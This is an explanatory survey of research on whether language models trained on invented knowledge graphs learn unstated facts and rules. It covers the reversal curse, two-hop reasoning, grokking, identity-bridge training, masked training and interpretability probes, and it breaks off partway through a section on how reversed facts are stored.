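# Whether Models Trained on Synthetic Knowledge Encode Implied Facts and Unstated Rules

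## Stated facts, implied facts and rules in a synthetic database

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them, and it picks up facts in the process. After training on enough sentences about Abraham Lincoln, a model will complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with the right town. Ordinary text implies far more than it states. Anyone who reads that Ben is Ann's husband can conclude that Ann is Ben's wife, and after reading about a few hundred couples they can work out the general rule, even if no sentence states it. Since at least 2020, researchers have asked whether trained models also encode these implied facts and unstated rules. Many of them use small artificial databases in which the experimenter wrote every fact and rule and knows exactly which ones were in the training data.

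When a model trained on internet text names Lincoln's birthplace, it is hard to tell how it learned the answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that it may have drawn the answer from a biography, or may have met the same question in training and memorised the reply. Deleting the question from the training data would not settle the matter, since a paraphrase or a French version might remain. They instead invented 100,000 people, drew a birth date, a birth city, a university and other details at random for each, and trained models from scratch on the resulting biographies. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) had already used an invented corpus to study reasoning in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, since it lets an experimenter check whether a model inferred a fact or read it.

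The difference matters to anyone who hopes to use a model as a "microscope AI". The essay *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* uses this term for a network that people train on data and whose internals they then examine to learn what it found, instead of letting it act in the world. If such a network holds only the facts written in its training text, examining it reveals nothing that searching the text would not.

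When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on only one wording of each invented biography, it could reproduce the text, but after training on questions about half of the people, its accuracy on the other half was near zero. Varying the wording largely fixed this. A wrong answer about an implied fact is therefore hard to interpret unless the model can answer questions about the stated facts behind it. For this reason, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests recall of stated facts before testing any logic.

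### A family of four

A knowledge graph is a database of facts written as triples of the form (subject, relation, object). The triple (Ann, husband, Ben) means that Ann's husband is Ben. Let a training text contain three facts about one family:

- (Ann, husband, Ben)
- (Carl, mother, Ann)
- (Dora, brother, Carl)

These are stated facts, and each triple is an atomic fact. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on a database much like this one. It had 1,000 invented families of ten people, eight kinship relations, and a bare sentence for each fact, such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Julian Scott Wall".

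The text does not contain (Ben, wife, Ann), but that fact follows from the first triple. It is an inverse fact, and the rule behind it holds for all people x and y:

(x, husband, y) ⇒ (y, wife, x)

Reversing a fact changes both the order of the names and the relation, since swapping the names alone would make Ann Ben's husband. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines reversal as the step from A R B to B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse of R. A symmetric relation such as "spouse" is its own inverse. Some relations have no single inverse. If Carl is Dora's brother, then Dora is Carl's sister, but if Dora were a boy, the inverse of "brother" would be "brother". Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing pairs that are always inverses, such as husband and wife, or by assigning one inverse to each relation, as Zhu and colleagues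 do when they pair father with son and uncle with niece throughout their database.

Nor does the text contain (Carl, father, Ben). To reach it, a reader has to combine two stated facts, that Carl's mother is Ann and that Ann's husband is Ben. This is a two-hop fact. Ann is the bridge entity: she links the two premises and then drops out, so that neither the question "who is Carl's father?" nor its answer mentions her. The rule is:

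(x, mother, y) and (y, husband, z) ⇒ (x, father, z)

Stepfathers break this rule in real life. In the database it has no exceptions, because the experimenter used it to generate the facts.

Many experiments on chaining use a more general form. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, give the model a subject followed by two relations and ask for the final entity, so that "Carl, mother, husband" should yield Ben. The combined relation never gets a name of its own, and one rule covers every pair of relations:

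(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) ⇒ (h, r₁, r₂, t)

The model has more to learn with kinship words, because it can't infer from the word "father" itself that it means a mother's husband, and it needs a separate rule for each such combination. A result on one form of chaining may not hold for the other.

### Training texts with and without rule instances

The text might also describe a second couple, with both (Eve, husband, Finn) and (Finn, wife, Eve). This pair of sentences is a rule instance because it contains both the premise and the conclusion of a rule. Neither sentence states the rule, but together they are evidence for it. Whether a training text contains any rule instances is probably the most useful fact to know about an experiment in this field.

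If a text lists the husbands of a thousand women but never gives any man's wife, a network trained from scratch on it has no way to connect "wife" to "husband", and neither would a perfect reasoner. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, tested the equivalent case for chaining facts. When they kept every atomic fact in the training text but removed all the chained examples, their model failed on every kind of chained question. Many failures on reversed facts come from a weaker version of this condition, in which only the new training text lacks examples of the rule. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), researchers took Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model already trained on general text, and trained it further on randomly paired husbands and wives, stated in one direction only. Its accuracy on the reverse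 questions stayed at zero, although it had presumably read about other married couples before and could have learned the rule from them.

In the other kind of experiment, the training text still doesn't state the rule, but it includes examples of the rule for other entities. A model can in principle learn the rule from these complete cases and apply it to the incomplete ones. Kim and colleagues gave their models all 36 facts about each of 500 families. For another 500 families, they withheld every father and mother fact, 12 per family, and tested whether the models could supply them. Zhu and colleagues stated both directions of each relation for their training families and only one direction for their test families. Kassner and colleagues included all the premises and 90% of the conclusions in the training text and tested on the remaining 10%.

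Most of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from whether the training text contains instances of the rule. When it contains none, a model trained on "A is B" usually fails to produce A when asked about B, a failure known as the reversal curse. Papers that report avoiding the curse have often used training text with many such instances, so their results are compatible with the failures reported elsewhere.

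This distinction does not explain every conflict between results. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used a database of 40,000 sentences and withheld only 200 reverse facts. Rule instances were therefore plentiful, yet a model trained in the ordinary way scored near 0% on the missing 200. Some of Kim and colleagues' models, which also had plenty of instances, were almost always right. Something else must explain the difference, such as the word order of the question or the details of training.

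In their chaining experiments, Wang and colleagues state every atomic fact in the training text but build chained examples from only 95% of them. They call these facts in-distribution (ID) and the other 5% out-of-distribution (OOD). If the text contains the chained example "Carl, mother, husband, Ben", then (Carl, mother, Ann) and (Ann, husband, Ben) are ID facts. If Eve's family appears only in single triples, its facts are OOD. The label is a little misleading, because the model has read the OOD facts and can recall them, but it has seen no example in which one of them forms part of a chain.

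### How a transformer predicts the next word

The networks in these experiments are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, eight or twelve in most of the small models described here. Each layer adds two things to the vector at a given position. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time and often does the recalling of facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, slightly simplified here, as

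h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. That vector is a hidden state. After the last layer the network converts the hidden state into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the highest score gives the prediction. For the input "Carl, mother, husband", the state at "husband" has to end up favouring Ben, and it can learn about Carl and his mother only through attention.

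Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine what each layer does, so that the correct word scores higher. In next-token training, the model predicts each word using attention only to the words before it. Given "Ann husband Ben", it is trained to produce Ben from Ann, but never Ann from Ben. In masked training, the experimenter hides words anywhere in the sentence, and the model predicts them from the context on both sides.

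Many training runs also use weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A network can fit the same text either by memorising every chained answer separately or by storing the atomic facts and a procedure for combining them. When the text contains many chained examples, the second solution is more compact, and weight decay favours compact solutions.

Models usually memorise before they generalise, which produces the effect known as grokking. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, describe three stages: the model fits its training data early, continues to do badly on new cases for a long time, and eventually reaches a very small error on them. Wang and colleagues' model had fitted its training facts after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on unseen ID chains had never exceeded 9.2%. It approached full accuracy on them only after roughly fifty times as much training.

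Grokking depends heavily on the strength of weight decay. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), no runs with weight decay of 0.01 or less grokked, all runs between 0.1 and 1.0 did, and none did at 5.0. However, *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) gives a model in which delayed generalisation persists without any weight decay. Still, a report that a network failed to learn a rule is less convincing if the experimenter stopped training early or tried only one setting.

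### Right answers, reusable steps and readable rules

A model might complete "Ben wife" with "Ann" even though its training text never stated that fact. Papers draw three different conclusions from results like this, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that the model answers the implied question correctly. Accuracy on withheld facts is enough to establish this, provided that guessing cannot explain the score. In Kim and colleagues' database, a method that uses the family and the relation but ignores the subject is right one time in three. Even a high score can be misleading about whether the model has learned the rule. Kassner and colleagues' model completed 98% of the withheld symmetric facts, but it also reversed nearly every relation that was not symmetric.

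Correct answers do not establish the stronger conclusion that the model computes them from stored facts with a reusable operation, one that would work as well on any other couple as on (Ann, husband, Ben). Coda-Forno and colleagues found that masked training gave perfect accuracy on the withheld reverse facts of their invented database. However, the network's internal state for a fact was far from its state for the reverse fact, and they could not detect a consistent linear operation that maps one to the other. They think the network stored two separate entries, though their test would have missed a nonlinear operation.

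Researchers mostly look for such a step with two tools, which *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains for non-specialists. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion into word scores to a hidden state from a middle layer, showing which words already score highest there. For "Carl, mother, husband", one would check whether Ann ranks near the top in the state above "mother". Wang and colleagues found the bridge entity this way at layer five of their eight-layer network. The lens can miss information that the network holds in some other form, and it does not show whether later layers use what it finds.

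Activation patching tests that use directly. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again but replaces one hidden state with the corresponding state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to Paris, that state carried the information that decides the answer. In the family example, one would replace the state above "mother" with a state from a query about another child and see whether the model now names the husband of that child's mother. When Wang and colleagues made replacements of this kind, the effect on the final answer was very weak before grokking and grew a great deal during it, which is good evidence that the network came to rely on the bridge entity.

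The most ambitious conclusion is that an investigator can read the rule itself from the network's internals, for example that husband and wife are inverses, and not only individual facts such as Ann's marriage to Ben. Investigators usually use a probe, a simple model fitted to predict some property from hidden states. The common linear probe has the form ŷ = g(W h + b), where h is the hidden state, W and b are fitted to labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the hidden states but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the network uses it.

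A network could apply a rule reliably through a reusable step, but in a form that no available probe detects. Kim and colleagues came close to reading a rule from a model that had learned to supply missing parents. They fitted a matrix for each relation to the model's hidden states and found that the transposed "husband" matrix, with its rows and columns exchanged, could be used to identify wives, although they knew in advance which two relations to compare.

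## Why a model taught "A is B" often cannot answer with A

One way to test whether a model learns implied facts is to teach it each fact in one direction and then ask for it in the other. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) did this with fictitious celebrities. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate names with matching descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The training sentences always put the name first for 30 of these people and the description first for another 30, with 30 wordings of each fact. They fine-tuned GPT-3, which had already been trained on general text, on these sentences. They then asked it about each person in both directions, using wordings that were not in the training data.

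The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, gave these results:

| Order in the training text | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50% is partly an effect of the scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.)

A model that scores zero might still have learned to favour the right name slightly without ever ranking it first. To check, Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description and compared the log-probability of the correct name (the logarithm of the chance that the model assigns to it) with that of a name drawn at random from the same set. Across four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, two statistical tests found no significant difference in any run, and in eleven of the twelve the random name was on average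 slightly likelier. They also raise the concern that a model could infer the reverse fact and still be unlikely to state it, because language models imitate what people write. The comparison partly addresses this, since a general tendency to avoid naming anyone would lower both names equally, and the correct one should still be likelier.

Changing the training settings did not help, nor did switching to Meta's Llama models or enlarging the dataset more than tenfold. The effect also appeared in text that was not about people. In another experiment, Llama models trained on instructions of the form "Answer *question* with *answer*" or "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*", and then had to answer the questions. They were right more than 80% of the time when the instruction had put the question first, and less than 7% of the time when it had put the answer first.

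Berglund and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real knowledge. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For instance, it could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which of these facts the training text contained, or in which order.

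Later models still show the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* includes fine-tuning tests on Qwen-3.5, a recent reasoning-oriented model from Alibaba. It scored 81% to 100% on facts in the order it had learned them and 0% to 3% in reverse. However, the test allowed only 32 tokens per answer, which left almost no room for written reasoning.

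### Finding a person from a biography

Earlier training still affects how a fine-tuned model behaves. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by training from scratch on their 100,000 invented biographies, each of which opened with the person's name. In the reverse task, which they called inverse search, the model received details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and had to supply the name.

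Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model questions that described a person and asked for the name, with answers, for half of the people and tested it on the other half. The model had therefore already seen both the format and the direction of the question. Its accuracy on the held-out half was still near zero, even on the easiest version, which supplied all six details and asked only for a first name.

Varying the wording had largely fixed the model's recall of stated facts, but it made no difference here. In the most varied dataset, every person had five biographies in different words, with the sentences shuffled and the full name at the start of each sentence. The failure persisted with as many as five million people and with networks about 5.5 times larger.

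Writing the text the other way round did help. In four further datasets, Allen-Zhu and Li moved the name to the second sentence, the third, or the very end, where a biography closed with "The person's name is Anya Briar Forger". Accuracy on questions asking for the name rose only when some details came before the name first appeared. As they point out, the task is then no longer an inverse search, because the text already presents the facts in the order of the question. The comparison is still useful because the kinds of people, facts and questions stayed the same, so the order of the text must account for the difference.

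Some reverse questions have no single right answer, so a low score on them is weak evidence that a model cannot recall facts in reverse. Allen-Zhu and Li drew birth dates for 100,000 people from 67,200 possibilities, so each date belongs to about one and a half people on average. The question "who was born on October 2, 1996?" may therefore have several answers. All six details about a person together almost always identify that person.

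Swapping the two sides of "A is B" does not always give a valid inverse, as *A Theoretical Analysis* also notes. "Ann is a doctor" does not imply that any given doctor is Ann, so a model that does not complete "A doctor is" with her name is behaving correctly. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by writing descriptions that each fit only one person.

### What next-token training rewards

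Next-token training on "Ann husband Ben" never makes the model produce Ann from Ben, yet the question "Ben wife" depends on exactly that prediction.

A very small network makes the point exact. Suppose that a single table Y holds all the network's knowledge, with a column for each input word and a row for each possible output word. The entry Y(Ben, Ann) is the support that the input Ann gives to the output Ben. To score the next word, the network adds up the columns of the words it has read, weighted by attention. *A Theoretical Analysis* derives what one training step on the fact does to this table. If L is the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction), p(Ben) the probability that the network currently gives to Ben, and β the share of attention that falls on Ann, then

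∂L/∂Y(Ben, Ann) = −β(1 − p(Ben))

∂L/∂Y(C, Ann) = β p(C), for every word C other than Ben

∂L/∂Y(C, Ben) = 0, for every word C

Training moves each entry in the direction that lowers the loss. The first line therefore raises the support that Ann gives to Ben, and the second lowers the support that Ann gives to everyone else. The third line shows that the column for Ben as an input, which the network uses when someone asks about Ben, does not change.

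For two-word sentences of the form "Ann Ben" and a table that starts at zero, the paper proves that the probability of Ben after Ann approaches 1 with training, while the probability of Ann after Ben stays at one divided by the vocabulary size. With a thousand words, that is 0.1%. Unlike in grokking, longer training does not fix the reversal curse in this setting. In the paper's experiment, a one-layer next-token model reached over 99% on the forward order and 0.00% on the reverse.

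Larger networks do not store facts in such a clean table. Their facts share weights, so an update for one prediction can disturb many others, and it could in principle store something about Ann in the representation of Ben. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update is "myopic" in that it depends on predicting B from A, not on a later need to predict A from B.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this explanation on multi-layer networks. Masked training, which sometimes makes the model recover A from B, gave reverse accuracies of 100%, 60.2% and 86.4% on three sets of invented facts. They then repeated the training without ever hiding A, though the model still had to predict the relation and B. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets. Since A remained visible in every sentence, seeing the two names together cannot be enough, and the model has to be trained to predict A.

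### A weight matrix for two couples

The argument from the table Y assumes that training can change each entry independently. In a real transformer, the corresponding matrix is the product of two smaller sets of weights, so changing either one changes many entries at once. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* proves that, even so, learning the forward entries does not fill in the reverse ones in a one-layer transformer.

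The researchers consider two equal groups of people, here wives and husbands, and train a network only on the forward facts. They fix the attention so that the network always weights the person and the relation equally. They also make the vector for "wife" the exact negative of the vector for "husband". This makes the reverse question easier than it would be in practice, because the network does not need to learn that the two relations are opposites.

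Many weight matrices would fit the forward facts perfectly. The proof uses an earlier result about gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training procedure. Among the matrices that score each right answer at least 1 higher than every wrong answer, gradient descent tends towards the direction of the one with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. A small nuclear norm means, roughly, that the matrix contains few and weak patterns.

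The matrix below is the proof's general solution for two couples (Ann and Ben, Eve and Finn), with every entry multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions. Columns are inputs and rows are outputs.

| | Ann | Eve | Ben | Finn | "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| **Eve** | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| **Ben** | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Finn** | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The network answers "Ann husband" by adding the column for Ann to the column for "husband". Ben gets 7 + 2 = 9, and the other three people get −3 each, so the answer is Ben. "Eve husband" gives Finn in the same way.

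The scores for "Ben wife" are the column for Ben, which is all zeros, minus the column for "husband". Ann and Eve each get 2, and both men get −2. The network narrows the answer to the two wives but scores them equally. "Finn wife" produces exactly the same scores. The entries that could break the tie are the four at the top of the columns for Ben and Finn, and training on forward facts leaves them at zero.

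The theorem holds for two or more couples, provided that the smallest-norm solution is unique. With a thousand couples, it predicts a thousand-way tie, which matches Berglund and colleagues' finding that GPT-3 was no more likely to give the right name than a random one. In a one-layer network trained on ten pairs, the weights matched the predicted pattern, and the ranking of the correct reverse answers stayed around where it had started.

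The inverse relation was built in, so a missing rule cannot explain this failure. Using an invented database, Zhu and colleagues similarly attribute reversal failures to the order of the training text, and they find that showing facts in both orders largely removes the failures.

### The identity bridge

The same paper proposes a remedy called an identity bridge, which adds sentences that connect each person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". It adds no reversed facts to the text. The nuclear norm explains why such empty statements can help.

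Consider the four entries that link the members of one couple, counting only the weight each has beyond the corresponding entries for unrelated people. Let l be the link from Ann to Ben, which the training text states, and g the link from Ben to Ann, which the reverse question needs. Let f and m be the links from Ann to herself and from Ben to himself. The proof shows that these four entries contribute

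√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

to the nuclear norm. With forward facts only, l has to be at least 1 and nothing requires the others. Setting l = 1 and f = m = 0 turns the expression into 1 + |g|, so any reverse link makes the matrix more costly and the cheapest choice is g = 0.

The identity sentences also force f and m to be at least 1. With f = l = m = 1, the quantity being minimized is √5, or about 2.24, if the reverse link g is 0, but only 2 if g = 1. Setting g to 1 makes all four entries equal, so one pattern can represent them instead of two. In the full problem, the entries for different couples constrain one another, and the theorem guarantees only that g is positive and that the correct reverse answer scores higher than every other. This is enough for the network to answer "Ben wife" with Ann, although it has never had to predict Ann from Ben. In the ten-pair experiment, the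 network learned to answer all the reverse questions.

The method needed adjusting for a real language model. On the randomly paired names where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had scored zero, adding "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" did not help. The model learned to copy the name in the prompt, and completed "The wife of Bob is" with Bob about 60% of the time. Replacing the sentence about Alice with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeating each forward fact six times raised reverse accuracy to about 50%, both for husbands and wives and for parents and children, with 100 pairs in each test.

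The effect is large but fragile. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but dropped to about 10% with three-token names. Accuracy also depended on weight decay. It was 12% at a setting of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

The successful wording also weakens the claim that the recipe adds no information. "The name of Alice is Alice" is empty, but "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" uses the word "wife", makes Alice the word to predict, and expresses the rule that "wife" reverses "husband" for this couple. A reader who knows that Alice's husband is Bob could substitute "Bob" for "Alice's husband" and learn that Bob's wife is Alice. The two wordings are equivalent in the theory, but only the informative one worked in the language model. The result shows that a next-token model can answer reverse questions without being trained on any reversed facts, but it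 does not show that empty sentences are enough.

### Stored under one name

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, object that open questions understate what a model has learned. The model may have stored the fact but fail to retrieve it when it starts from B. They fine-tuned six chat models on the celebrity sentences of Berglund and colleagues, leaving out the people described in both orders, and tested each fact with open questions and four-option multiple choice.

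When the facts put the name first, the models showed the reversal curse, scoring between 0.3% and 3.9% on open reverse questions. Given four names to choose from, they answered the same questions correctly between 64.8% and 78.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. So these models could use a fact learned as "A is B" to answer a question about B when A was one of the choices.

When the training facts put the description first, the models scored between 84.6% and 94.2% on open questions that gave the description and asked for the name, the same order as in training. When they had to choose from four names, their scores on the same questions fell to between 22.3% and 31.4%, close to chance.

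To explain both results, Lin and colleagues propose that models start recall from names. They asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. For facts taught with the name first, when the question gave a description and asked for the name, 82% to 97% of what the models wrote down had a name as its subject. In the family example, the question "Is Ben's wife Ann or Eve?" supplies both candidates, so a model can recall Ann's husband and Eve's husband, then pick the woman whose husband is Ben. Each step runs in the direction the text taught. If the text had always put the description first, recall from a name would fail, and the options would mislead the model. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne, but when given four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the work and chose him.

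A simpler explanation for the good scores is that a model picks the name that appeared alongside the description in training and ignores the sentence's meaning. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that it cannot fully explain the scores, because names and descriptions also appeared together in the sentences that put the description first, where scores were near chance.

The objection refutes the strong reading of the reversal curse, that a model taught "A is B" gains nothing it can use for questions about B. But it does not show that the network also holds a link from B to A. If training had stored each fact without a direction, the multiple-choice scores should not depend so heavily on which half of the sentence came first. The results fit the weight matrix for two couples, where the columns for Ann and Eve hold the marriages and the columns for Ben and Finn are empty.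 The model can read Ann's column when a question mentions her, but not when it mentions only Ben.

A model can sometimes find the missing name or text by writing out intermediate steps. When Allen-Zhu and Li asked GPT-4 for the sentence before or after a given one in *Pride and Prejudice*, it gave the next sentence correctly 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. But it could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the given verse's number, for example 9:5, subtracting one, and recalling the text of 9:4. Copies of the Bible print numbers both before and after the verses, so the training text contained both orders the model needed, verse then number and number then verse.

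## Whether seeing other facts in both directions teaches the inverse

Most of the training texts in the previous section stated their facts in only one direction. In a fairer test, the training texts would describe the tested couples in one direction and many other couples in both.

Berglund and colleagues had included some celebrities described in both orders, but these examples did not help their models reverse the facts about the others. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, ran a similar test with invented symbols. They paired 10,000 entities with 10,000 others at random and trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on sentences such as "a12 a64 has a feature b54 b42". The text stated every pair in this direction and 5,000 of them also in reverse, as "b54 b42 is a feature of a12 a64". With next-token training, the model scored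 0.0% when tested in reverse on the other 5,000 pairs, whether the names had two, three or five words.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, trained a network on even more evidence of the inverse rule. Their database linked 1,000 entities through 20 relations, each with an inverse, such as "contains" and "subset_of". The training text held all 20,000 forward facts and 19,800 of the reversed ones, and about one training sequence in eight showed a fact and its reverse side by side. The network still scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals, although it could recall the forward facts and could reverse a fact in its prompt. With the relevant training sentence back in its prompt, it answered the missing reversals well. It had learned to reverse facts in its prompt, but not facts stored only in its weights.

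### A question that keeps the word order of the text

A reversed question usually changes both the relation and the order of the names. Zhu and colleagues separated these two changes. They generated small three-person knowledge graphs, each with one pair of inverse relations (father and son, husband and wife, or uncle and niece), one symmetric relation (friend, brother or spouse) and a job for each person. The training graphs included the family and friendship facts in both directions, while 500 test graphs left out one direction. The researchers turned each graph into ten paragraphs, choosing among four wordings for every fact and shuffling the sentences. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style network on all of this text, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about the training graphs only.

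If a test graph contains "A is the father of B" but omits "B is the son of A", the question "Who is the son of A?" asks for the missing fact. A model has to connect "son" with "father" to answer it properly, but the names come in the same order as in the training sentence, because the question gives A and asks for B. With suitable settings, the model answered more than 95% of these questions correctly for both inverse and symmetric relations. Accuracy was far lower when the question gave B and asked for A.

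The high score is weaker evidence than it seems that the model learned the inverse. In a test graph, each person comes first in at most one sentence about another person, so a model that ignored the word "son" and named whoever followed A would be right every time. This shortcut fails on the training graphs, where the middle person of the three comes first in two such sentences and only the relation word tells them apart, but no test question requires the model to make that choice.

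Accuracy on the same-order questions fell when Zhu and colleagues gave the model more examples of the rule by adding training graphs. With the same 500 test graphs throughout, it dropped below 5% at 200,000 training graphs. They attribute this to limited memory, since each added graph gives the model more names to store. Two other results support this explanation, as recall of stated facts also fell towards zero and adding layers recovered much of the loss.

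### Names the model has never seen

Adding training graphs did help on a different test that required no recall. The prompt stated a fact about two new people and began its inverse, as in "A is the father of B. B is the son of". With 2,000 training graphs, accuracy was near zero. With 5,000, it was 18% for inverse relations and 34% for symmetric ones, and with 10,000 it reached 95% and 97%. When the researchers phrased the second sentence as a question, accuracy rose sharply later, after 20,000 graphs, and reached about 85%.

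Varied wording mattered as much as quantity. With 10,000 graphs but only one paragraph for each, accuracy on inverse relations was 13.5%. Ordinary pretraining on web text did not teach the skill either, as the published GPT-2 small scored 6% on inverse relations. Its accuracy stayed below 40% after further training on 30,000 graphs but reached 99% after training on 50,000.

In a logit-lens analysis, the networks trained on 10,000 graphs or more began to rank the correct name higher among likely next words around layer five, and it was close to first by the last layer. In the network trained on 2,000 graphs, the name still ranked behind more than a hundred other words at layer eight, rose for two layers and then fell back.

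It is less certain what the networks learned at that point. Each prompt names only two people, so a model could finish the second sentence by copying the name that the sentence has not yet used. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such shallow matching may solve some of their prompts. Their two-layer network reached about 85% on unseen names but scored near zero on the withheld facts about the test families, so it could complete the pattern in a prompt without being able to retrieve a person's father from stored facts.

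### One vector for each person

Next-token training does not always fail. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave each entity its own single vector instead of a multi-token name. They used six pairs of inverse relations and split the entities into two groups in a 5:3 ratio. The training text stated every fact about the larger group in both directions and every fact about the smaller group in one randomly chosen direction. They then tested the missing directions.

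Wang and Sun scored the networks by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the correct answer in the model's ranking, so 1.0 means the correct answer always came first. Networks of 1 to 18 layers scored from 0.81 to 0.98. But when each entity had a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy on the missing directions was 0.0% at every depth they tried.

They attribute the failure partly to inconsistent representations. When Ben is the subject of a question, the network builds a representation of him from his name in its lower layers. When he is the answer, it builds one in its upper layers, and nothing in training forces the two to match. Learning that Ann's husband is Ben may therefore change how the network represents Ben as an answer but not as a subject. With one vector per person, the network can use the same vector in both roles. The argument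 from the table Y in the previous section then need not apply, because it treated the entries for Ben as an input and as an output as unrelated numbers.

Their second explanation is interference between similar names. Let a and b be the representations of two people, which one layer builds from the unit activations u and w. If g_a and g_b are the gradients that training would like to follow for each person, one step of size η changes a by

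Δa = −η(‖u‖² g_a + (u·w) g_b)

Because of the second term, training on a fact about one person also changes the representation of the other, by an amount that grows with the overlap u·w between their names.

To test both ideas, Wang and Sun trained a network to predict the next entity's internal representation instead of its name, which forces the entity's representations in the two roles to agree. This model could reverse many withheld facts. Its performance dropped as more people shared a first name or surname, and improved when they gave each name its own storage units. These changes require knowing in advance where the network represents entities, so they support the explanation more than they solve the problem.

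This result seems to conflict with that of Lampinen and colleagues, whose next-token network failed to learn reversal even though its entities were also single tokens. Wang and Sun, however, trained only on the second entity of each fact, continued for three million steps, and reported the best test score of any saved version of the model. Lampinen and colleagues used more relations and surrounded each fact with random tokens. Neither study varies these choices one at a time, so it is unclear which of them matters. Single-token names may be necessary for a next-token model to learn reversal in this way, but they are evidently not sufficient.

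### Training the model to predict the first name

Masked training gives much more consistent results. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed this early on with GLM, a family of models that can train either by ordinary next-token prediction or by filling in blanks with the text on both sides visible. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of GLM on the fictitious celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, with the name always first and no reversed facts in the text, and then asked for names from descriptions. After next-token training, both sizes scored 0%. After training on blanks, the smaller one scored 88% and the larger one 74%.

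Coda-Forno and colleagues used the database of Lampinen and colleagues to test which blanks matter. The masked network supplied every missing reversal, while next-token training supplied almost none. They also tried a variant for ordinary left-to-right models, which puts a copy of the sentence with a word blanked out before the complete sentence, so that the model learns to produce the complete sentence, including the missing word. This variant scored 99.5%.

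As the previous section described, accuracy fell to 0% for both methods when training never blanked out the first entity. For the left-to-right variant, blanking out that entity was nearly enough by itself. The masked network succeeded reliably only when training sometimes blanked out the first entity and sometimes the second. The researchers also trained a masked network to predict the first entity and the relation but never the second entity. It scored 0% even on the stated facts in their original order, so seeing the second entity as context at every training step did not teach the network to produce it.

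Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether masked training merely links two names, so that either one calls up the other. They prompted the trained networks with the wrong relation. If the text contains "A > B", then "B < A" is correct and "B > A" is false. Given "B >", the networks never produced A. The rule instances presumably helped, since they show how the two symbols relate.

The left-to-right variant did worse on natural sentences, scoring 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words and 45.0% on fictitious celebrities, both well below masked training. The two methods used different pretrained models, so the training method may not be the only reason for the gap.

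### One stored fact or two

A model that answers in both directions might store one fact and retrieve it in either direction, or it might store two facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues argue for two separate entries based on two tests in the MLP layers, at the position where the model has to supply the missing entity. For 20 facts, they measured the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors, between the states for "A > B" and "B < A", and compared it with the distance to other facts.

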